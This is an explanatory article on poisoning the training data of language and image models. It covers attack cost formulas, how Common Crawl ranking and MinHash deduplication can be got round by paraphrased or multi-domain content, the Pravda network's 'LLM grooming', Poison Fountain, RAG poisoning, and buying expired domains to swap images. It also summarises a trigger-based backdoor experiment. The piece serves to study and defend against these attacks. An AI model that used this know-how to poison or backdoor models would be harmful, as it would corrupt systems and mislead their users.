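# Why the Number of Poisoned Samples Is Hard to Limit in Web-Scraped and User-Contributed Training Data

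## What a poisoned sample is and what limits the number of them

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training examples. Someone with no access to a company's computers can still influence its model by leaving material where the company will later collect training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the earliest known attack to 2006. It targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Hundreds of papers have followed. Defences typically assume that the attacker controls at most a stated number of examples, but a developer who takes data from the open web or from the public usually has no good way to work out that number.

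### Where training data comes from

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge general corpus. In fine-tuning, developers then fit the model to a task or a manner of answering with far fewer, selected examples, such as answers that people wrote to sample questions. One common rule for pretraining calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), so even a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called it infeasible to check datasets of this kind by hand.

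Most of that text comes from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically downloaded pages, supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. To collect this kind of data, a crawler downloads pages from sites that don't block it, and an extraction program strips out menus and layout to leave plain text. Rule-based filters then discard pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, or are full of symbols or repetition. The Dolma 3 pipeline also keeps only pages that a classifier rates as English with a probability above 0.65, drops pages whose quality score is below a threshold for their topic, and removes duplicates.

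An outsider controls none of this, so to them the survival of any one page is a matter of chance. Graf and colleagues express that chance as an inclusion probability, p. To get n documents into the final set, an attacker has to attempt about n/p injections. Getting 250 documents in takes about 2,500 attempts if one in ten survives, and about 25,000 if one in a hundred does.

Developers also train on data from users, who edit encyclopedia articles, report errors, label images, rate products and talk with chatbots. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) notes that many practitioners build datasets out of the emails or uploaded files that a system receives, with nothing to keep malicious people from contributing. Contributing bad data takes no skill. *Data Leverage* (2020) lists false profile details and random clicking among the ways one person can do it. Sometimes an attacker doesn't even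 need an account. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on spam filters in which attackers sent ordinary-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The filter marked the emails as spam because of the sender and later learned from them, so it began to treat ordinary wording as evidence of spam.

### Poisoned samples, backdoors and triggers

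A poisoned sample is a training example (a document, an image, a rating, a conversation) that an attacker made or altered to change the trained model. Intent is part of the definition. According to *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024), a few users of the discussion site Reddit posted more than 160,000 times in a forum where people simply count, which gave them a dedicated token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-3. Their posts were not poison, because the users weren't trying to affect the model, but they show how much material a few people can produce.

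Accidental errors are also much less dangerous than deliberate ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that modern networks tolerate large amounts of random mislabelling, but that some attacks have worked when crafted examples made up as little as 0.001% of the data.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor by continuing to train a half-trained open model on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. The model learned to switch from English to German whenever a particular string appeared. Without the string it kept writing English, and similar strings had little effect. A developer who tested such a model on ordinary prompts would see nothing wrong. Other poisoning attacks use no trigger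 and aim to lower a model's overall accuracy or change its answers to a few specific inputs.

### Adding samples and altering them

Papers on poisoning differ in what they let the attacker do to the dataset. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) lists six cases in which the attacker may insert, delete or modify samples, singly or in certain combinations, up to a stated maximum. Changing examples that a developer already holds normally requires a break-in or an accomplice, so Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider this less realistic than adding examples. An attacker can add examples whenever the developer collects data from places where strangers can write. The attacker may send them directly, such as to a chatbot or a spam filter, or put them on the web and wait for the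 developer to collect them. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) assumes the second approach, in which the developer gathers the poisoned examples along with many benign ones, and the attacker never learns what else the training set contains.

Attackers can add records to open sources because these sources accept material from strangers. An intruder who alters a stored dataset of a million records can corrupt at most a million. Added records enlarge the dataset, so the number of clean records doesn't limit how many an attacker can add.

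An attacker can sometimes alter a sample without breaking into anything. Some developers publish or keep only a list of web addresses and download the content later, so whoever controls one of those addresses can swap the picture behind it.

### Count, rate and "unbounded"

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned samples in a training set. The poisoning rate is their share of the set, by documents or by tokens. The same count gives a lower rate in a larger set. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, they come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that suit a model with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

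A limit stated as a rate can mislead. A seemingly strict allowance of 0.1% of tokens would admit about 7,100 such documents into the smaller corpus and about 155,000 into the larger one.

Formal work on defences usually assumes a limit on the number of poisoned samples. In the standard version, used in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the attacker may insert and remove a bounded number of samples. But Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, object that many practical settings have no explicit bound. Someone who posts poisoned samples on the web can always post more, and someone who poisons contributed data can pose as several users, known as a Sybil attack.

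"Unbounded" here means that the defender cannot justify, in advance, any upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. The actual number in any dataset is finite and may well be zero. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. "Unbounded" also doesn't mean that poisoning is free.

A developer can simply assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples, but published figures vary widely. Ramirez and colleagues report that researchers usually restrict the attacker to less than 30% of the samples. Vassilev and colleagues mention an intrusion detector whose designers assumed that less than 2% of training examples were malicious. Wang and Feizi observe that what a defence can tolerate may be as low as 0.1% of the dataset. None of these figures measures how much an attacker could place in a given corpus. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*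 tries to use evidence, citing estimates that bots make up 5% to 15% of Twitter users and suggesting that the share of hidden attackers might be similar or higher. This inference is loose because most bots are not meant to influence training data, and because one account can post thousands of times, so the share of accounts is a poor guide to the share of samples.

### What holds the number down

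Four things limit how many poisoned samples an attacker can add: the cost of each sample, the cost of each identity, detection, and time.

Poisoned samples are cheap. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images. That is 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each.

Identities matter where a site requires an account or restricts what each account may do. The simplest ones are also cheap. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) quotes $0.004 to $0.03 for a Hotmail account, so a thousand would cost $4 to $30. The same paper acknowledges that device fingerprinting, behaviour analysis, limits on posting speed and layered fraud checks all raise the price. The quoted price is for a bare mailbox, and a developer can't infer from it what an account with a phone number, a purchase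 history or years of normal activity would cost.

Detection can be fast, and Carlini and colleagues note that Wikipedia editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average. But it mainly limits the number of poisoned samples when that number is large. Vassilev and colleagues write that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, and are less effective against stealthy attacks. A large number of identical pages is easy to spot, but a few hundred varied ones among hundreds of millions may not be, so a detector that would catch a million poisoned samples might still miss a thousand.

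Time is the one limit that an attacker cannot easily remove with money. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker cannot backdate a sample, so an attack that began last month cannot add samples to last year's data. But time alone does not cap the number of samples. If each account may post r times a day, A accounts can produce at most r × A × T samples in T days. The developer may know T, and the website may enforce r, but the total has no limit unless A is also limited.

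### Why a low price leaves no ceiling

A simple formula brings the costs together. Let F be the attacker's fixed cost, for preparing the material and the means of spreading it, and let c be the cost of each attempted sample. Then n attempts cost

C(n) = F + c × n

and an attacker with a budget B can afford at most

n = (B − F) / c.

To calculate a ceiling, the defender has to divide by c, so the result depends heavily on how small c is. If B is $1,000 and F is $100, the attacker can afford 900 attempts at $1 per sample, 90,000 at one cent, and nine million at a hundredth of a cent. A defender who misjudges the budget by a factor of two gets a ceiling that is wrong by roughly the same factor. It is much easier to misjudge a tiny c by a factor of a hundred, and that error changes the ceiling a hundredfold.

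The same calculation covers the other limits. If an account costs a and carries m samples before the site closes it, it adds a/m to the cost of each sample. An account that costs $0.03 and lasts for 100 posts adds $0.0003. Filtering lowers the inclusion probability p, and each sample that reaches the training set costs c/p. If c is $0.0003 and one attempt in a hundred survives, each poisoned sample in the final set costs $0.03. The $900 from the example would still pay for 30,000 of them, and 250 would cost $7.50. These figures are illustrative, but they show that filtering can multiply the cost per sample many times and still leave it affordable when the initial cost is very low.

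Raising the fixed cost F may instead deter many would-be attackers altogether. It does little to restrain a well-funded attacker who has already paid it, because each further sample costs as little as before.

The cost per sample, c, need not stay constant as the formula assumes. As volume grows, site operators notice and close accounts sooner, so later samples cost more than earlier ones. This surely happens on many platforms. But to calculate a limit on the number of poisoned samples from it, a developer would have to know when the cost starts to rise, and how steeply, on thousands of sites it doesn't run.

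A developer can limit the number of poisoned samples more easily when it knows who writes the data. Suppose that forty paid annotators each write 500 examples for a fine-tuning set of 20,000. If the developer can justify assuming that at most two of them work for an attacker, then the set holds at most 1,000 poisoned samples, or 5% of the examples, whatever the attacker's budget. The quota limits what each person can contribute, and the developer can check identities before anyone starts. *AI Product Security* (2023) recommends this kind of control, with only verified members allowed to contribute, and describes crowdsourcing as riskier because the developer has little control over who takes part.

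A known ceiling can still be too high to be safe. A ceiling of 1,000 samples, for example, is four times the 250 documents used in the pretraining experiments. Souly and colleagues also warn that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less thoroughly. The ceiling also assumes that the forty names belong to forty different people. If annotators can open second accounts or pass their work on to strangers, the developer can only guess at the limit.

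## One publisher, many web pages

A crawler collects web addresses, and an address rarely shows who owns it, so a developer who trains on a crawl has no list of publishers to start from. One organisation can register as many domains (names such as example.com) as it can pay for, and can create any number of subdomains (news.example.com, sport.example.com) under each. Software can fill the pages from a database, so a site with a hundred thousand pages takes little more work to run than a site with a hundred.

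A publisher who wanted ten thousand different articles used to have to pay writers, or copy one text and risk developers discarding the copies. A language model can now retell one story in a thousand wordings, or in forty languages, for very little money. The Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions, has made plans on this scale. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 of the agency's internal documents. The documents describe about 200,000 web pages for Germany, with hundreds of edits a month, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The agency also planned imitations of Wikipedia, and at least three existed before a hosting company blocked them.

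### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl can't download the whole web, and the way it chooses pages is the first limit on a publisher of this kind. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer there, explained the procedure on a public mailing list in reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The crawler keeps a database of candidate addresses. It finds them in the previous crawl, in a small side crawl just before each main one, and in sitemaps, the files in which a site lists its own pages. Each address then gets a score:

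- start with the page's own rank;
- add a little for every day since the last download, and more if the crawler has never seen the page;
- subtract a little for every day since the crawler last came across the address;
- subtract a penalty if the page was missing or unchanged last time.

The crawler drops addresses that score below a threshold, sorts the rest by score, and works down the list until a host or domain reaches its limit. The bonus for unseen pages favors a publisher who constantly generates new ones, but the limit per domain restricts how many of them are crawled. Common Crawl already applies a similar limit when addresses enter the database, and sets it for each domain according to a measure called harmonic centrality.

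Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain is to all the others in the network of links. If d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between domains v and u, then

H(v) = the sum of 1 / d(v,u) over every other domain u.

Suppose one owner has 88 sites that all link to each other. Each site gains 87 points from the others, because each of them is one step away. If one of the 88 then gets a single link from a famous site that is two steps from ten million domains, those domains are now three steps away and add a third of a point each, about 3.3 million in all. Common Crawl considers the measure harder to manipulate with artificial links than PageRank, the older measure. This example illustrates why, since linking the owner's sites together adds only 87 points to each.

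The 3.3 million points show its weakness. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Burns (2026), who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, tells marketers that one link from a site deep in the web's core could do more than dozens from isolated sites. Burns also describes a free tool that shows the rank of millions of domains over time, so anyone trying to raise a site's rank can check whether their efforts are working.

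The definition of a domain matters too. Replying to Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, Nagel wrote that the crawler counts a domain at one level below the registry's suffix, such as .com. Subdomains therefore share one allowance. In an extreme case, the index of the crawl that Hugging Face describes counts all the blogs on Google's Blogger service as the single domain blogspot.com.

A second registered domain, however, brings a second allowance. If domain number i may contribute at most Lᵢ pages, then a publisher with D domains can place at most

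L₁ + L₂ + … + L_D

pages in one crawl, and the publisher chooses D. At an illustrative $10 per domain and 500 pages per allowance, domain fees add two cents to the cost of each crawled page. The limit acts on the domain. It restrains the owner only to the extent that domains cost money and good links are hard to get.

### Removing duplicates

Crawls contain many repeated pages. Common Crawl reports fewer unique texts than page captures in its monthly archives, so developers who want a clean corpus have to remove duplicates themselves. For exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one text per fingerprint. A single changed character produces a new fingerprint, so developers also look for near-duplicates, often with a method called MinHash:

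1. Split each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words.
2. Use a hash function, which turns text into an arbitrary-looking number, on every run, and keep only the smallest number. Repeat this with many different hash functions. The resulting list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.
3. Compare signatures. For any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals J, the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. The proportion of matching numbers is therefore an estimate of J.
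4. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so cut each signature into b bands of r numbers and pick out only pairs that agree on at least one whole band. A pair has a chance of 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ of being picked out.

With 14 bands of eight numbers, MinHash is almost certain to flag two documents with a J of 0.9 as near-duplicates. At 0.75 the chance is 77%, at 0.5 it is about 5%, and at 0.3 it is below 0.1%.

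These figures mean that MinHash catches a press release republished under a new headline, on any number of domains. It will usually miss two retellings of the same story by a language model, because they share names and stock phrases but few runs of five words. A translation shares almost none with the original. MinHash therefore limits how often one wording can appear, but not how many different wordings can. Developers could compare meanings instead, but a hundred honest newspapers reporting one election result would then look like duplicates too.

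### Quality filters and blocklists

Quality filters score each page separately. They are unlikely to reject a fluent article about a news event, and they cannot detect that a thousand acceptable pages have the same owner.

Sometimes a technical detail keeps a page's text out of the crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined sites linked to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media. Most of the sites load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. DFRLab checked several archived pages and found empty shells. Press releases on the same domains didn't need JavaScript, and Common Crawl archived them in full. A publisher who learned of the problem could fix it with an ordinary web template.

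Blocklists act on domains or addresses. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the news-rating company NewsGuard doubts that they can work against Pravda, a large network of pro-Russian sites, because the network keeps adding domains and could replace blocked ones within a day. NewsGuard adds that Pravda copies its material from other outlets, so the same claims would still come from those outlets.

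The second objection is sound, but the first is too pessimistic for training data. A new domain has few links, so it starts with a low rank and a small allowance in the crawl. When an established domain is blocked, its owner loses a rank and allowance that may have taken a year or more to build.

None of these steps targets the owners of websites. Governments and hosting companies can, and the European Union tried this in July 2025 by imposing sanctions on the company behind the Pravda network.

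### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is unrelated to the older site Pravda.ru. NewsGuard dates the network's launch to April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat, and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The sites republish posts from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, often in translation, and publish no reporting of their own.

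The latest count comes from CheckFirst, a Finnish research company that has tracked the network with DFRLab. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages as of November 6, 2026. The previous version of the dataset held just over 7 million articles. An earlier total on DFRLab's public dashboard, which collects new articles every hour, was 3.7 million.

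Counts of sites vary more than counts of articles. NewsGuard found 150 domains in early 2025, while Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* cites the American Sunlight Project's count of 182 domains and subdomains. Part of the difference probably comes from what each group counted as a site. Many of the sites, such as NATO.news-pravda.com and Trump.news-pravda.com, are subdomains of a single registered domain and would share that domain's allowance in Common Crawl.

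The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated in early 2025 that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours. The network has kept publishing despite sanctions. DFRLab reported in *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) that more than twenty of the network's sites carried an unsupported story in early February 2026 about a call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister.

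Hardly anyone reads these sites. NewsGuard cites web-traffic estimates of 955 visitors a month for one English site and 1,006 for another. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network probably exists to influence AI models, a practice it named "LLM grooming", and DFRLab considers this almost certain. The inference is reasonable, though a contractor paid per article might also produce millions of pages that nobody reads. The network's purpose affects the count because a propaganda article is a poisoned sample only if someone made it to change a model. The documents that Bloomberg obtained state outright that the Social Design Agency has this aim.

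### Pravda pages in training corpora

DFRLab has the most direct evidence that the network's pages reach training data. It found 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in the entire Common Crawl archive as of November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab credits the increase partly to the site's sitemap and suggests that Common Crawl's software had begun to treat the domain as more valuable. This fits a contributor's report in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* that Common Crawl samples links from sitemaps only for "important" domains.

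Until then, the crawl limits had evidently kept out almost all of the English site, which had been growing since 2023. Most of it stayed out even afterwards. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* had earlier counted 257,800 articles on news-pravda.com, the main English portal. If the two counts cover the same pages, 40,000 is at most 16% of the site, and probably less, because the portal kept publishing. The limits slowed this publisher for a year or more, but a developer couldn't have used them to state a maximum in advance, because the crawl allowance itself grew.

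DFRLab calls 40,000 pages "paltry" beside the billions in Common Crawl. One monthly crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if a single crawl had included all 40,000, they would be 0.002% of the total. But 40,000 is also 160 times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, which was 250. DFRLab cites that experiment as a warning, but the comparison is weak because those 250 documents were all designed to train one response to one rare string, while Pravda's articles cover thousands of subjects and contain no known trigger.

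Archived pages must still pass a developer's filters. Measuring how many do would require tracking them through a pipeline, as Graf and colleagues did with injected comments. DFRLab instead looked for traces in a finished model, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is the version before Meta trained it to hold conversations. Researchers typed in the opening sentence of a known article and let the model continue. If the continuation matches the real article almost word for word, the text was very probably in the model's training data.

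Pravda itself could not be tested in this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab tried older propaganda:

| Material | Pages in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
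| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No match |
| Glassbridge articles loaded with JavaScript | Empty shells in the pages checked | No match |
| A press release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, circulated through Glassbridge | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The RT result shows that state propaganda can get through a large company's pipeline and leave a trace in the model. It doesn't show which copies left the trace, since other sites may have carried the same text. The Reliable Russian News result is harder to interpret, because a model can train on a page once and never be able to recite it. The 10,000 pages may have been filtered out, or the model may have trained on them without retaining their wording. DFRLab takes the result as a sign that presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee presence in the training set.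 That is true, but the result is consistent with either explanation.

DFRLab goes further and writes that Pravda's growth in the archive "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". Its evidence doesn't support so much confidence. It counted Pravda pages in the archive and found other propaganda in a model, but nobody has yet found Pravda's text in a model that trained on it.

### Two audits of chatbots

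Most of the public alarm about Pravda comes from NewsGuard's audit of March 2025. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. In 56 responses, they linked directly to Pravda stories containing false claims.

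Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues repeated the exercise with different rules in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard. Three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five used obscure details found only in Pravda stories, such as a claim about 13 Pentagon-supervised laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

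Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%) and used those links to support a false claim in four of them.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Claims or questions | 15 claims, each asked in 3 ways | 13 questions, each asked 8 times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
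| Linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The gap between 33.55% and 5% has several possible causes. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a bad actor, and some included instructions for bypassing the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim but urged caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for both choices and for not publishing its list of prompts. Their test was smaller and asked for a "yes" or "no" first, which may have made the chatbots more careful. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users meet these claims.

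The more useful result is that how often Pravda links appeared depended on the question. Each question produced 32 answers. The three well-known claims produced no Pravda links in 96 answers, NewsGuard's questions produced 14 in 160, and the obscure ones produced 20 in 160. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot uses whatever it finds. They argue that if the network had groomed the models successfully, the links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

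That explanation accounts for the links better than the false answers. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the 21 cases, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. Something else, possibly invention by the model, must account for at least some of these errors. The researchers concede they can't rule that out.

Data voids also don't make flooding harmless. A publisher who invents a story creates a void, because nobody else has written about it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a fair point about Pravda's strategy, but another publisher could hold a negligible share of the web and still supply nearly every page on a chosen subject.

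More recent tests have focused on such subjects. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on thinly covered topics. On contested claims, 70% of Claude's 128 answers repeated contested or false material from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites, as did 71% of Mistral's. The topics were chosen because they lacked good sources, so these rates don't apply to questions in general, but they do suggest that newer models still have the problem.

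These results don't measure what the chatbots learned in training. Alyukov and Makhortykh (2025) confirm in *Additional methodological details appendix* that all four chatbots in the Harvard study could automatically search the web. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. A model is very unlikely to have been trained on that article and released to the public in so short a time.

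### Poison Fountain and the Reddit group

Pravda's operators have to build their own sites and wait for them to gain rank, whereas Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks other people to let it use their sites. According to Futurism, it gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned material. The material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and the organisers promise "a practically endless stream" of it. Their stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

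The usual problem is one owner with many domains. Here the domains belong to different people, and only the poison has a common source. Each participating site brings its own rank and allowance in the crawl, at no cost to the organisers. A developer who blocked all these sites would also lose their legitimate pages. Duplicate removal would help if the stream repeated itself, but much less if it kept producing new code.

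A large supply still doesn't guarantee an effect. Developers can look for the hidden links, or run code and discard what fails. The web was also full of buggy code before January 2026. Unless the new bugs follow a pattern a model would learn, they may mostly add random noise, which does far less harm than crafted examples. Futurism reports no measurement of how many sites joined or of any damage to a model.

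The Reddit group r/poisonai also dates from January 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) put its following at 46,000 in August. Members post invented news, hoping that AI systems will take it for fact. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes one headline, "FDA rules vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup". People write the posts by hand, so the wording varies, and the posts are on one of the best-connected domains on the web. But they all share one group address, which a developer can exclude in one step. Reddit has left the group alone because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

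### Training or live search

The group's best-known success came in June 2026. Members had made up a story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, Trump on June 7. A site called WKNA 49 then published it as news. When people asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead, its AI feature, Search Assist, answered that he was. This almost certainly wasn't a case of poisoned training data, although AdNews wrote that the language model had "absorbed" the information.

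A chatbot can get a false claim from the web in two ways. In training, the text changes the model's parameters, and the claim stays there even if the original page disappears. In live search, the software finds pages after the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. The parameters don't change, and the claim usually goes away once the page is corrected or the software stops retrieving it. The British think tank Demos calls planting false material for live search to retrieve "RAG poisoning", according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.

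The details in AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo Search Assist Reportedly Falsely Claimed Donald Trump and JD Vance Died* (2026) together point clearly to live search, rather than training, as the source of the false answer. The answer cited the WKNA 49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. The incident is dated June 25, only 18 days after the supposed death, which leaves very little time to collect data, train a model and release it. DuckDuckGo also fixed the result soon afterwards, saying that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. The quick fix proves little by itself, because a company can also filter a model's answers to hide a claim it has learned.

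The same reasoning applies to a hoax that Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents as a training attack. A journalist spent 20 minutes on a web page that claimed first place in a nonexistent hot-dog-eating contest, and leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. One page was enough because a search on that subject found little else. The hoax doesn't show how many pages it would take to teach a model the same claim in training.

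To show that the pages affected a model's training, a researcher would need to test with search switched off. The researcher would pick a claim that appeared only on the suspect sites and ask two similar models about it, one with training data that ends before the pages went online and one with data that ends after. If only the later model repeated the claim, training would be the most likely explanation.

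## Buying expired domains and timing edits to Wikipedia

The owner of a large network of websites can publish millions of pages without knowing which of them a developer will train on. In a paper published in 2023 and revised in 2024, Carlini and colleagues looked for places where an attacker could know. They asked how malicious data gets into a dataset at all, whereas hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that the attacker could alter a training set and studied the damage or the defences. They found that an attacker can buy websites that a published dataset already points to, or edit Wikipedia just before it is copied.

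### Lists of links

A collection of five billion captioned images takes up several hundred terabytes, and anyone who distributes copies may run into copyright and privacy problems. Maintainers therefore often publish only a list of image addresses and captions, and developers download the images themselves, sometimes years later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that changes the images in the meantime.

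The simplest way to carry out the attack is to buy expired domains. Registrars lease domain names for short periods, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. The new owner controls what every later download from that domain receives, without needing to know when the downloads will happen. But the buyer can't add entries to the dataset's list of URLs or change the captions.

To find out how much was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale and ranked these by images per dollar. The revised paper adds three datasets from 2023. The last column below is each dataset's size multiplied by the share that $1,000 would buy, so it is approximate.

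| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
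| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 38,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |

The oldest datasets have the largest share of expired domains, but they are so small that spending $1,000 on those domains gives an attacker control of only a few hundred images. The same amount gives control of about 750,000 images in COYO-700M. That dataset was already vulnerable when it was released, because collecting it took nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

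### Money sets the number

The first images are the cheapest. At $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M, they cost about 0.15 cents each, but $1,000 buys only 0.05%, at an average of about half a cent each. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues used a budget of $10,000, which bought 0.06%, or about four cents an image. The prices date from different years and the shares are rounded minimums, so the exact rate of increase is uncertain, but the cost per image clearly rises quickly as an attacker buys more.

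A defender can calculate the most images an attacker could control by buying expired domains. If 0.71% of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains, the limit would be about 2.9 million images, whatever the attacker's budget. But this limit holds only for the day of the measurement, because more domains expire every month. An attacker can also get around it by hacking a live website or paying its owner to change a picture.

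This attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To check whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged about 15 million requests a month. Some requests came from ordinary crawlers and visitors, so the researchers counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains, including some from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For CC3M, 64 of 2,401 internet addresses a month met these criteria.

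Over six months, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. CC3M had at least 29 a month and LAION-400M at least 10. The billion-image lists had fewer, because people usually download smaller selections from them. Their server answered every request with an error message, so nobody received a false image.

### A test on LAION-400M

Carlini and colleagues tested whether the purchasable images would be enough to change a model by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. CLIP learns to match pictures with text and classifies a picture by finding the label that fits it best.

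For the first attack, the researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple". For each label, they selected 1,000 dataset entries that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains available to buy. They replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture to make the model give that picture the chosen label. This worked for six of the ten labels. Each attempt used 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten labels would have cost no more than $1,000 in total.

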